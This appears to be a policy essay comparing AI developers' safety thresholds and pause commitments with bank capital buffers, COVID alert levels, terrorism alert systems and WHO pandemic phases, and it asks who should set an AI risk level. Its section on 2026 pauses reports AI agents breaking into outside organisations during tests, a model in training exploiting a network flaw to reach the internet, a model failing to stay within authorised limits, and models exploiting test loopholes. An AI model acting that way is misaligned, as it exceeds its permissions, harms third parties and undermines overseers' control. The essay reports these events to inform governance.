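Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses. The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra layer of capital that a national authority can require when lending across the economy has grown dangerously fast. The authority releases the buffer when trouble comes, so that banks can take losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives a default in three steps:

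1. Divide all credit to households and non-financial companies by the country's GDP.
2. Subtract the long-term trend of that ratio. The difference, in percentage points, is the credit gap.
3. Turn the gap into a buffer, as a share of the bank's assets weighted by risk. The buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 and 2.5% from a gap of 10. In between it rises in a straight line: buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8.

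If credit stands at 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points. That is halfway between 2 and 10, so the default buffer is 1.25%.

The Committee compared the credit gap with other warning signs in past banking crises and chose it because it performed best overall. Bank profits, for example, gave a good signal in the United States and Britain before the crisis of 2008 and in Spain before the early 1990s, but did poorly elsewhere. But the Committee warned that the gap "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times", and it expects authorities to use judgement. They must calculate and publish the default regularly, take it as a starting point, and explain what other information they used. They should review the decision at least every quarter.

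Regulators have used this freedom. ECB (2019), a publication of the European Central Bank, describes European authorities as starting from buffer guides and then weighing other economic and financial data and qualitative assessments. Lithuania, for instance, had announced a buffer of 0.5%. The Committee's formula gives that figure at a gap of 3.6, but an outsider can't infer the gap from the rate, because the authority may have given other factors more weight.

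According to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, critics of the default doubt that the gap suits the buffer's purpose, that it warns of crises early enough (especially in emerging economies), and that anyone can measure it well. The article accepts many of these points but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. The Basel rules have also become more targeted, and current guidance from the BIS, the bank for central banks, includes a buffer for a single sector, such as home loans.

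For AI, this design is useful mainly because it makes departures from the formula visible. If a published formula gives level 3 and the level-setter announces level 2, everyone can see the difference and judge the reasons. Without a formula, they would see only the 2. But a level-setter determined to announce level 2 can always write a justification, so guided discretion on its own strengthens only the deterrent that comes from the published record. A stricter version would let the level-setter go above the formula's result alone but require an outsider's consent to go below it.

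The timing of changes in the Basel design should probably be reversed for AI. Authorities announce increases in the buffer up to 12 months ahead because banks need time to raise capital, but they cut it immediately in a crisis because banks need the relief. An AI developer that finds a danger needs to tighten its threshold immediately, and any loosening should be delayed. In the worked example, most of the jump from 4 to 9 might come from the chance to launch before a rival does next month. If any loosening took effect only after three months, the rival would already have launched, and much of the temptation to loosen the threshold would be gone.

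### Britain's COVID-19 alert level

In May 2020 the British government tied the end of its lockdown to a five-level risk scale, but within three weeks its lockdown policy no longer matched the risk level. Level 4 meant that transmission was "high or rising exponentially", and level 3 meant only that the epidemic was in general circulation.

The UK government's *Our plan to rebuild* described a second step out of lockdown, to begin no earlier than Monday 1 June. It could include a return to school for three year groups of younger children, a phased opening of non-essential shops, sport behind closed doors and more local public transport. The government would make these changes only if five tests justified them and they were "warranted by the current alert level".

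The government eased the lockdown on 1 June although the level was still 4. Schools began to take back more pupils, shops began to open and up to six people could meet outdoors. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had suggested that the level would come down, but Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, ruled that it should not, according to PoliticsHome's *Chief medical officer ruled Covid alert level must not come down*. When Johnson confirmed the easing, he left out the condition about the alert level. Although the scale had no level between 4 and 3, Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, said the country was "transitioning from level four to level three", as PoliticsHome's *Dominic Raab defends lockdown easing from Monday* reports.

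It took some days to settle even who set the level. The plan gave the job to a new Joint Biosecurity Centre. On the Monday of the easing, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, said that the centre "still formally needs to come into existence". A day later Johnson's spokesman insisted that it was operating, but said that the chief medical officers of the four nations had the final say, according to The Independent's *Chief medical officer Chris Whitty made decision not to lower UK alert*. Asked whether ministers had overruled Whitty, the spokesman replied that the easing was cautious and rested on the five tests. These covered hospital capacity, falling infections, supplies of tests and protective equipment, and the risk of a second peak.

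Whitty's independence held up well, since he kept the level at 4 when ministers plainly hoped for a 3. But he controlled only the level, while ministers kept control of schools and shops. When the two conditions conflicted, ministers relied on the one they judged themselves. They had also made delay harder by telling organisations in the plan to prepare for 1 June. Each school that rearranged its classrooms and called back its staff made missing that date more disruptive. The document that set the condition therefore also gave ministers a reason not to keep to it later, which is a mild case of time inconsistency.

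The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, complained that the British government's three phases, three steps, five tests and five alert levels overlapped and were not explicitly linked to the lifting of Covid restrictions. A plainer rule would have been "no second step while the level is 4, unless the chief medical officers agree in public to an exception".

The government may have been right to ease restrictions. Later in June the chief medical officers accepted the centre's recommendation to move to level 3. The UK government's *Update from the UK Chief Medical Officers on the UK alert level* cites a steady decrease in cases in all four nations. But easing at level 4 taught the public that the level did not mean what the plan had stated, and the government had to issue its next warning to people who had learned this.

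### What AI companies have promised

The broadest promise dates from May 2024, when 16 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and to explain how it had chosen those thresholds. Under the commitments, outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed one. Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

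That is a severe consequence, but it applies only at thresholds that each company sets for itself, with input from governments "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, and signatories may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. The only penalty for backing out therefore comes from the published record. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and that promise probably helped to produce the 12 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues counted in 2025.

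Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a trial version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 revision added an exception. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

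Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. But the clause has some merit. A company that states in advance when it will depart from its rule, and promises to announce it, is using a form of guided discretion, which is better than making an unconditional promise and dropping it without notice.

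The conditions are weaker than they look, though. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards to stop only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Four times as many attempts would then get through on OpenAI's model. OpenAI could argue that overall risk had hardly changed, because those users could have gone to the rival anyway. OpenAI itself would also judge whether the conditions applied. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible than the old one but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be that they work.

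Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Calvin listed the change among his reasons to doubt the company, describing it as the end of its "unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

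Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In the reply that thezvi reproduced, he argues more broadly that Anthropic improves the whole industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He also points out that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. He estimates that this delay probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months.

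The delay is evidence that a company can hold back without a pledge. But it doesn't answer the critics' main concern, which is whether outsiders can count on such restraint. Anthropic weighed the arguments for and against release at the time and chose to wait. The same process could favour release on another occasion, and the pledge was meant to settle the decision beforehand. Anthropic could also delete the pledge if it accepted some months of criticism, which puts a rough upper limit on how strongly the pledge had ever bound the company.

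### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the two companies paused some of their work several times. Most of these pauses followed something going wrong, and only one is clearly linked to a published threshold.

- **OpenAI, 7 August.** The company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. This is close to what its framework prescribes, since a Critical rating requires safeguards during development. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, the company confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
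- **OpenAI, August.** The company paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. This came after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Worry about Astra's rating may have played a part too, so the cause is mixed.
- **Anthropic, August.** The company stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had found in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. This was a response to events.
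- **OpenAI, September.** On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This too was a response to an event.
- **OpenAI, late September.** The company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later presented the decision as part of meeting its safety standards. A test result lay behind this one, but the framework of April 2025 has no High or Critical level for staying within authorised limits.

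The companies on this list stopped, at considerable expense, when almost nothing obliged them to, which could support doubts about the value of pre-commitment. Each company also chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside could have predicted any of those choices from its published rules.

The thresholds also didn't fit most of these cases, because they rate what a model is able to do, whereas the trouble in July and September came from what models did and from weak containment. A developer could promise in advance that if a model gets out of its test environment, training stops until a named outsider has reviewed the cause. OpenAI has since built part of the system needed to carry out such a promise. ITHome reports that its "Control Room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on each research team to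 build its own switch. That capability doesn't establish which events would lead OpenAI to give the order.

The Critical rating created pressure to change the rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by 18 August, after Astra had come near the threshold. The new monitoring alone adds about 20% in computing costs, and a consequence of that size is easier to promise while no model is near the threshold.

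### Gaming, surprises and rivals

Developers can game a threshold on purpose, but it can also happen unintentionally because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in their tests. The Basel Committee expected similar behavior from banks, so its credit-to-GDP gap counts credit from every source, including lenders that aren't banks. Moving loans to another part of the financial system therefore doesn't lower the gap. An AI threshold should likewise count what a model can do with the tools and other models that users will connect to it.

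The Committee also asks authorities to check the gap against other figures, such as asset prices and surveys of credit conditions, because a fall in GDP alone can raise the gap. Similarly, a model's score can rise just because the test questions were in its training data. Gaming is thus a better reason to use several measures, and to look closely when they disagree, than to have no threshold, since a developer without a threshold has no need to game the measures.

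Unforeseen cases are harder to deal with. Nobody who wrote a framework in 2025 seems to have planned for a crowd of test agents attacking another company, and a list of every such event would be long and still incomplete. Developers still need to commit in advance, however good their judgement, because Kydland and Prescott's result holds even for a decision-maker who foresees everything. They can do this without predicting the event by setting a default for surprises, such as "If something happens that these rules don't cover, we stop the affected work and tell the regulator within a day."

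The objection about rivals is the most serious, because it can undermine the original plan as well as the promise. In the worked example, the developer held back because release was worth 4 and the harm was 6. If a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model next week, most of that harm will happen anyway, and the developer might give up 4 to prevent only 1. Its place at the frontier might also go to someone more careless. This is essentially Amodei's case for flexibility.

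How far this argument holds depends on facts the developer has a strong incentive to misjudge, such as whether the rival is months behind or has better safeguards. Delay can also help a lot even if the rival does follow. Amodei himself credits the months in which Anthropic limited access to its Mythos models with giving many companies time to secure their systems. If waiting avoids 5 of the 6, holding back is right even in a race. A developer's promise to pause unless a rival has released something comparable is therefore reasonable only if someone else decides whether that has happened.

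Bank regulators faced the same difficulty, since a country that demands more capital from its own banks may lose business to foreign ones. They responded with a rule called reciprocity. The country where the borrower lives sets the capital buffer, and a foreign bank's home authority must apply at least that buffer to the bank's loans there. An AI version would make a threshold a condition of selling in a country, for domestic and foreign developers alike. It would not cover models that anyone can download, and governments would have to agree on what they are measuring. In Seoul, 27 countries committed to developing shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Until those shared thresholds exist, each company's promise will depend on its guess about what the others will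 do.

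## Deciding who sets the level: lessons from terrorism alerts

Whitty could hold Britain's COVID alert level at 4 because the prime minister did not make the final decision. Terrorism alerts provide a longer record of how much it matters who sets the level. From 2002 to 2011 the United States had a public scale, and a member of the president's cabinet set its level. In Britain, a centre of intelligence analysts has set the level for international terrorism since 2003 without needing a minister's agreement.

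### The American colours

President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002 with a directive, HSPD-3. It had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). At first the attorney general chose the level. In 2003 the task passed to Tom Ridge, the head of the new Department of Homeland Security. He consulted the Homeland Security Council, which was made up of the president, the vice president and senior cabinet members and officials.

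The directive applied only to federal agencies. The national government had no power to order states, cities or companies to protect themselves, so for everyone else a colour was only advice. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007), the main study of the system, points out that the directive defined risk as a combination of an attack's likelihood and severity but didn't state what evidence made a risk "high". The system was vaguer than its predecessor, an American government plan from January 2001 that listed the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each alert level.

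In practice, the government used almost only two of the five levels. The national level never went below yellow, and by mid-2007 it had gone to orange eight times. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* confirms that green and blue were still unused when the government began to review the system in 2009. The government used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there had uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. It then lowered the level for aviation to orange and kept it there. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) shows all flights still at orange three years later. Its advice to the public, to keep an emergency kit and report anything suspicious, would have applied equally at yellow.

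Officials sometimes changed the alert level for reasons other than a change in the threat. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the Bush administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise it again when the war began. An unnamed official told reporters that the aim was to avoid having to raise it to red, which would shut public buildings and might cause panic. Shapiro and Cohen call this the first publicised case of such a change.

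That September the department tightened its internal standard to raise the level only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". Less than two years later, after the London bombings of July 2005, Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, raised the level for public transport, although he said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. A month later he lowered it because there were no specific threats. That had also been true when he raised it, so a transit manager could learn very little from either change.

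### The weekend before the 2004 election

The best-known accusation of political use comes from Ridge himself. On 29 October 2004, four days before the presidential election, Al Jazeera broadcast a video message from Osama bin Laden. In his memoir, *The Test of Our Times* (2009), Ridge wrote that senior officials met that weekend to discuss the alert level. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, pressed to raise it, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, supported him. Ridge saw no new intelligence that justified an increase and wondered whether the argument was about security or politics.

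The national level stayed at yellow. An orange alert for financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington lasted from 1 August until 10 November, after the vote.

When the book appeared, Frances Townsend, who had been Bush's homeland security adviser, said politics had played no part in the discussion, and spokesmen for Ashcroft and Rumsfeld dismissed Ridge's suggestion. Ridge then softened it, saying he was not second-guessing his colleagues' motives. He had made a milder version of the complaint in 2005, when he told USA Today that some people had been "really aggressive about raising it, and we said, 'For that?'" Shapiro and Cohen read that remark as tacit confirmation of political pressure. The remark does show pressure to raise the alert level, but fear of missing an attack would explain that pressure as well as concern about votes would.

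Nobody can settle the dispute from the published record, which consists of recollections by people with reputations to protect. But the department's own standard for raising the level was detailed evidence of an imminent attack, and a video without details of a plot did not meet it. By that standard, Ridge was right to leave the level alone, whatever his colleagues' motives were. The standard was internal, however, and a cabinet member could set it aside, as Chertoff did the next summer.

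Some people suspected political motives even when an alert had good grounds. The August alert for financial firms named places and a sector. It was the only alert by mid-2007 that the public record links to later arrests, although nothing shows that it led to them. But it came three days after the Democratic convention. The day it was issued, Howard Dean, who had run for the Democratic nomination, said it was impossible to know how much of it was real and how much was politics. A poll that week found that 40% of Americans thought increases in the level were at least partly political. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, promised to abolish the system.

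### Did warnings help the president?

Robb Willer, then a sociology graduate student at Cornell University, published the study that critics of the system cited most often. He compared the timing of terror alerts reported in the Washington Post between 1 February 2001 and 9 May 2004 with Gallup's approval ratings of Bush, as The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) describes. Using time-series regressions, he found that the president's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose.

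A terror warning contains no news about the economy, so the second result needs explaining. Perhaps frightened people think better of their leader in general, or the warnings happened to come when other things were going well for Bush. Accounts differ on what Willer controlled for. Shapiro and Cohen write that the effect held after he allowed for the state of the economy. Southerly Buster (2004), a blog, quotes a press report in which Willer said he had controlled for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein, but not for good economic news.

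Most of the warnings Willer studied were also not changes in the colour-coded alert level. Shapiro and Cohen report that the president's approval rose by about 3 points on average after the level was raised, but it was raised only five times in the period Willer studied, once as the war in Iraq began. Wars tend to raise a president's approval for a while, and with five cases it is hard to separate the effect of the war from the effect of the alerts.

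Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, reached a different result. They used two national surveys and eleven surveys of Michigan residents, carried out between late 2001 and June 2004. Orange alerts made people more worried about another attack but had no effect on approval of Bush. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, people who were more worried were more likely to approve of him, but by spring 2004 they were less likely to.

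Their surveys could have missed a small, brief rise. Each Michigan survey took four to six weeks and reached fewer than 1,000 people, for a margin of error of about 3 points, roughly the size of Willer's whole effect. The reversal is harder to explain away, because it suggests that any benefit from frightening voters had disappeared by the election.

Experiments support part of Willer's explanation. In work by Merolla and Zechmeister, summarised by Vanderbilt University (2009), people under conditions of heightened terrorist threat blamed Bush less for policy failures, including the faulty intelligence on Iraq. Whitaker's 2012 dissertation, *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, found that warnings were associated with lower approval, and interpreted this as a sign that officials timed them strategically. If warnings tended to come when Bush's ratings had dipped, some of the recovery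 that Willer measured might have happened anyway. Warnings would then have had a smaller effect on approval than Willer's results suggest, but there would be more reason to think that officials issued them in the hope of raising it.

There is decent evidence that a warning could briefly help a president, at least in the first years after 2001, but weak evidence that anyone raised the level for that purpose. The first finding alone is a problem for anyone designing a scale, because even an honest official can't show that a decision was honest if their employer might gain from it and nobody has published what would justify a change in level.

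### Why people stopped acting on it

Shapiro and Cohen argue that the system failed because it gave people neither a reason to trust it nor anything specific to do. They start from Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If A is an attack and B is an alert, then someone who hears the alert should believe an attack is coming with probability

Pr(A|B) = Pr(B|A) × Pr(A) / Pr(B).

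Pr(B) is the chance of any alert, true or false. When people expect more false alerts, Pr(B) is larger and they learn less from an alert. The owner of a single building then divides the result by the number of targets the alert covers and applies the cost-loss rule to that figure.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack in any month, and the government issues an alert before 80% of attacks. People who think it also issues alerts in 2% of quiet months will put the chance of an attack during an alert at 29%. People who suspect it of raising the level in 20% of quiet months, because that suits the president, will put it at 4%. If protection costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents, it is worth buying once the chance of an attack on the owner's own target reaches 1%. Owners will therefore act on the trusted alert if it covers up to 28 equally likely targets, but on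 the distrusted one only if it covers three or fewer. The American alerts usually covered the whole country, which has far more targets than that.

Trust also tends to decline without any scandal, because an alert that deterred an attack looks the same as a false alarm. Officials can claim that an alert worked, but politicians would claim that whether or not it had. Shapiro and Cohen conclude that such a system needs a source of confidence other than politicians' word.

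A more detailed alert can make up for some lack of trust, but it may expose an intelligence source, and it implies that everyone it doesn't name can relax. Terrorists can then move to the unprotected targets. Shapiro and Cohen therefore propose that, before any alert, the federal government negotiate measures for each level with states, cities and companies. The people who have to act would then know what to do and would have helped decide it.

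The designers of the colour system had planned something similar. Agencies and local officials would have twelve months to propose what they would do at each level, and the Homeland Security Council would then choose the level that produced the actions it wanted. Most of the agencies and officials were busy with more urgent work and never wrote these plans. In two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what particular agencies should do at red. A security advisory issued with one orange alert suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID on their telephones.

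In a March 2003 poll, 73% of respondents could name the current alert level and 57% in a survey that year thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of it. Local officials also lost interest. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but did less for later ones.

Distrust may not have caused most of this damage. Utah raised its own level for the first orange alert but then stopped because later alerts had too little specific information. In another survey, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted to know more about the type, place or time of a threat. Extra shifts are also expensive, and most places got no federal money for them. Phoenix would probably have come to ignore vague nationwide alerts from an apolitical official too, though perhaps more slowly.

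The government set up a review in 2009 under Townsend and William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA. According to Lincoln Daily News (2009), the panel had 17 members from both parties, including mayors, governors and police executives, partly to give political cover for any changes. *Panel to Homeland Security*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the members disagreed about whether to keep the colours but all agreed that any future version of the system had to win back public confidence. They recommended three levels instead of five, according to Government Technology's *Revising the Homeland Security Color Coded Warning System*.

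Janet Napolitano, by then the homeland security secretary, went further and dropped the colours, which she said had "faded in utility" (Los Angeles Times, 2011). Written bulletins replaced them in April 2011, each describing the threat and giving advice. This reform addressed the vagueness of the colours, but the secretary still had the power to decide when to issue an alert.

### The British centre

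Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre opened in June 2003 in MI5's headquarters. It brings together staff from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments, and its head answers to the director general of MI5. The analysts consider the available intelligence, what terrorists are able to do, what they intend and how soon they might act. They then choose one of five levels, which the government defines by how likely an attack is:

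| Level | An attack is |
|---|---|
| Low | highly unlikely |
| Moderate | possible but not likely |
| Substantial | likely |
| Severe | highly likely |
| Critical | highly likely in the near future |

The British scale leaves out how severe an attack would be, which avoids one source of confusion in the American scale. Ministers, the police and the operators of public places decide separately what to do at each level.

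The separation helped in May 2017. The day after a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, the centre raised the level to critical, and Theresa May, the prime minister, announced it and put soldiers on the streets. With a general election sixteen days away, she was open to the same accusation as in the United States in 2004, but she could answer that analysts had chosen the level. They lowered it four days later, during the campaign.

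MI5's published history also shows that the centre changed the level more than a dozen times between August 2006 and the end of 2022, in both directions. But like the Americans, it never used the bottom two levels in that period. The definitions are public, but the evidence and reasoning behind a change mostly are not, so outsiders have to trust that the analysts are competent.

Despite that competence, the centre misjudged the threat in 2005. In late May it lowered the level from "severe general" to "substantial" because it believed no group had both the intention and the ability to attack Britain at the time. The scale then had more levels, and the government kept it secret. Six weeks later, on 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system.

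In its May 2006 report on the attacks, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that lowering the level had not been unreasonable given the intelligence available, and doubted that the change had made much practical difference. It also recommended more openness about the levels and what they meant, and the government began to publish them that August. Until then, according to Shapiro and Cohen, only officials and companies that ran critical services had received them, partly to protect sources and partly to avoid revealing to terrorists that the government knew about them.

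As far as the record shows, no minister had pressured the analysts. They were wrong because they did not know about the bombers' plan, and the level depended heavily on known plots. For example, if there is a 20% chance that someone is planning an attack, and the agencies would notice 60% of such plots, then seeing nothing should reduce the estimate to about 9%, which is still almost half of what it was. Analysts who take seeing nothing to mean that there is no threat will therefore lower the level too far.

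Independence did help afterwards, because the committee could assess the analysts' reasoning without first having to establish whose interests they had served.

### Who could set a level for AI

A government that wanted a public risk level for AI could copy the British division of labour. Standing analysts would set the level, and ministers would decide whether to restrict a model, warn hospitals or do nothing, and would answer for that choice. Ministers would keep every power to act and lose only the ability to adjust the level to make their decisions look better.

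The American record suggests two additions. The analysts should publish what kind of evidence would raise or lower the level, so that a dispute like the one in October 2004 would be about whether the evidence meets a written standard rather than what people remember of a video call. The companies and public services that would have to respond should also agree their measures beforehand. For a biological risk, for example, firms that synthesise DNA could agree to screen orders more strictly at or above a given level.

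Copying the British centre would still not be enough, because state agencies collect most of the intelligence on terrorism, while developers hold most of the evidence about AI models. Analysts who are independent of ministers but learn only what a developer chooses to tell them could repeat the mistake of 2005 with every new model. They would need a legal right to see test results and incident records, and they should state how much of the danger their evidence would probably reveal.

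With AI, governments may also be tempted to set the level too low. A president could hope to gain from a high terrorism level, but a government that has promised to lead the world in AI has reason to prefer a low AI risk level, as do developers. An unjustified alarm at least draws attention and questions, whereas a level kept too low has no visible effect until something goes wrong.

The United States now has a body that could propose such an arrangement. On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which takes its name from his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie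 Wiles, according to the announcement reproduced by Townhall (2026). Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also look at how companies report incidents. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February.

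The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to both promote AI and protect Americans. Trump asked it to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests, and its charter calls for dealing with threats while preventing overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton, who had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, defends the dual role by comparing AI with aviation, where, he said, the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time".

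The history of aviation is less encouraging than he suggests. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people, Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote civil aviation, because critics saw a conflict with its work on safety. By then accident investigation had belonged to a separate agency for two decades.

The Force's structure is normal for coordinating policy. A president is entitled to advisers who share his aims, and officials of this rank can make agencies cooperate. But the same structure would make the Force a poor choice to set the risk level, because Trump can dismiss all four leaders, he opposes new AI regulation, and Michael's department uses the technology. If the Force announced that the danger from AI was low, the public would have about as much reason to believe it as it had to believe the colour-coded terrorism alerts in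 2004.

So far nobody has given it that job. At its first official meeting the Force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on control of models and accountability for them. Stan reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. That week the Force's leaders also publicly warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting problems. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with the Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). News searches reaching into November turn up no report or recommendations from the Force itself.

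If it does recommend a public level, it could give the decision to career analysts under Clayton's office, which already houses the National Counterterrorism Center. They would have access to secret intelligence and some independence from the companies. The president could still fire their director, so Congress would have to write their authority to set and publish the level into law.

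## Protecting expert warning bodies from pressure

Even when scientists or career analysts set a risk level instead of ministers, people with a stake in the level can influence it. They can withhold evidence, cut the experts' budget, argue over definitions or contradict them in public. People have used all of these tactics against experts warning about epidemics, famine, volcanoes, storms and earthquakes, and many of the details are on record in inquiries, leaked documents and court cases.

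### Pandemic influenza in 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for pandemic influenza. The top phases depended only on where a virus was spreading. Phase 5 meant community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a full pandemic, meant sustained community spread in more than one region. WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April 2009, after a new H1N1 virus ("swine flu") had spread in Mexico, the United States and Canada, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases*.

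Over one weekend in May, Japan's cases jumped from 4 to 129, which suggested that the virus was spreading in a second region. CIDRAP News' *WHO is urged to go slow on declaring pandemic* (2009) reports that Britain, China, Japan and Mexico were among the member states that urged caution when WHO's annual meeting opened that Monday, 18 May. Alan Johnson, the British health secretary, warned that declaring phase 6 could set off costly and risky steps, such as switching factories from seasonal to pandemic vaccine, against a virus that so far seemed mild. He wanted WHO to consider severity as well as spread. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, told the meeting, "I will follow your instructions carefully." CBS News' *Nations Urge Caution Over Flu Response* reports that WHO "bent to their wishes."

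Later that week Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, defended flexibility over rigid criteria but said WHO had set no new criteria for phase 6, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO sticks with current pandemic alert phase*. Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June, more than three weeks after the meeting opened.

Johnson had a good argument about the design of the scale, because hospitals could not use it to judge how ill their patients would be. But he was asking for a new threshold when an outbreak was about to cross the old one, and his government was among those that would have to pay for the consequences. WHO and its members had not settled beforehand how to change the phases.

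A year later, critics mainly accused WHO of having declared the pandemic too readily. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so critics suspected that drug companies had wanted the declaration. Cohen and Carter (2010) reported in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, that Fred Hayden wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs while Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting. The guidance told countries considering such drugs that they would need to stockpile them. An expert group that collaborated on WHO's 1999 pandemic plan got all its funding from Roche and other makers of influenza drugs. WHO had also kept secret the names of the emergency committee members who advised Chan.

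Chan replied that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* reports that the scientists who worked on the 2004 guidance had declared their interests elsewhere. This defends the scientists better than it defends WHO, because a health ministry reading the guidance would not have seen those declarations.

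The definition of a pandemic was also disputed. For years a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Cohen and Carter reported that WHO removed the phrase in early May 2009, just as a mild virus was approaching phase 6. WHO denied altering its guidelines to drop references to severity, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2010).

A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, examined all this. Its report, published as WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), largely cleared WHO of wrongdoing but not of poor management:

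- The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions or tried to. WHO had delayed phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Eight of the 15 emergency committee members answered the reviewers' questions, along with an adviser. Some thought the declaration came too late, and none thought it came too early.
- The official definition of a pandemic depended only on spread, and the web page had contradicted it. By correcting the page without notice or explanation, WHO "invited suspicion of a surreptitious shift in definition".
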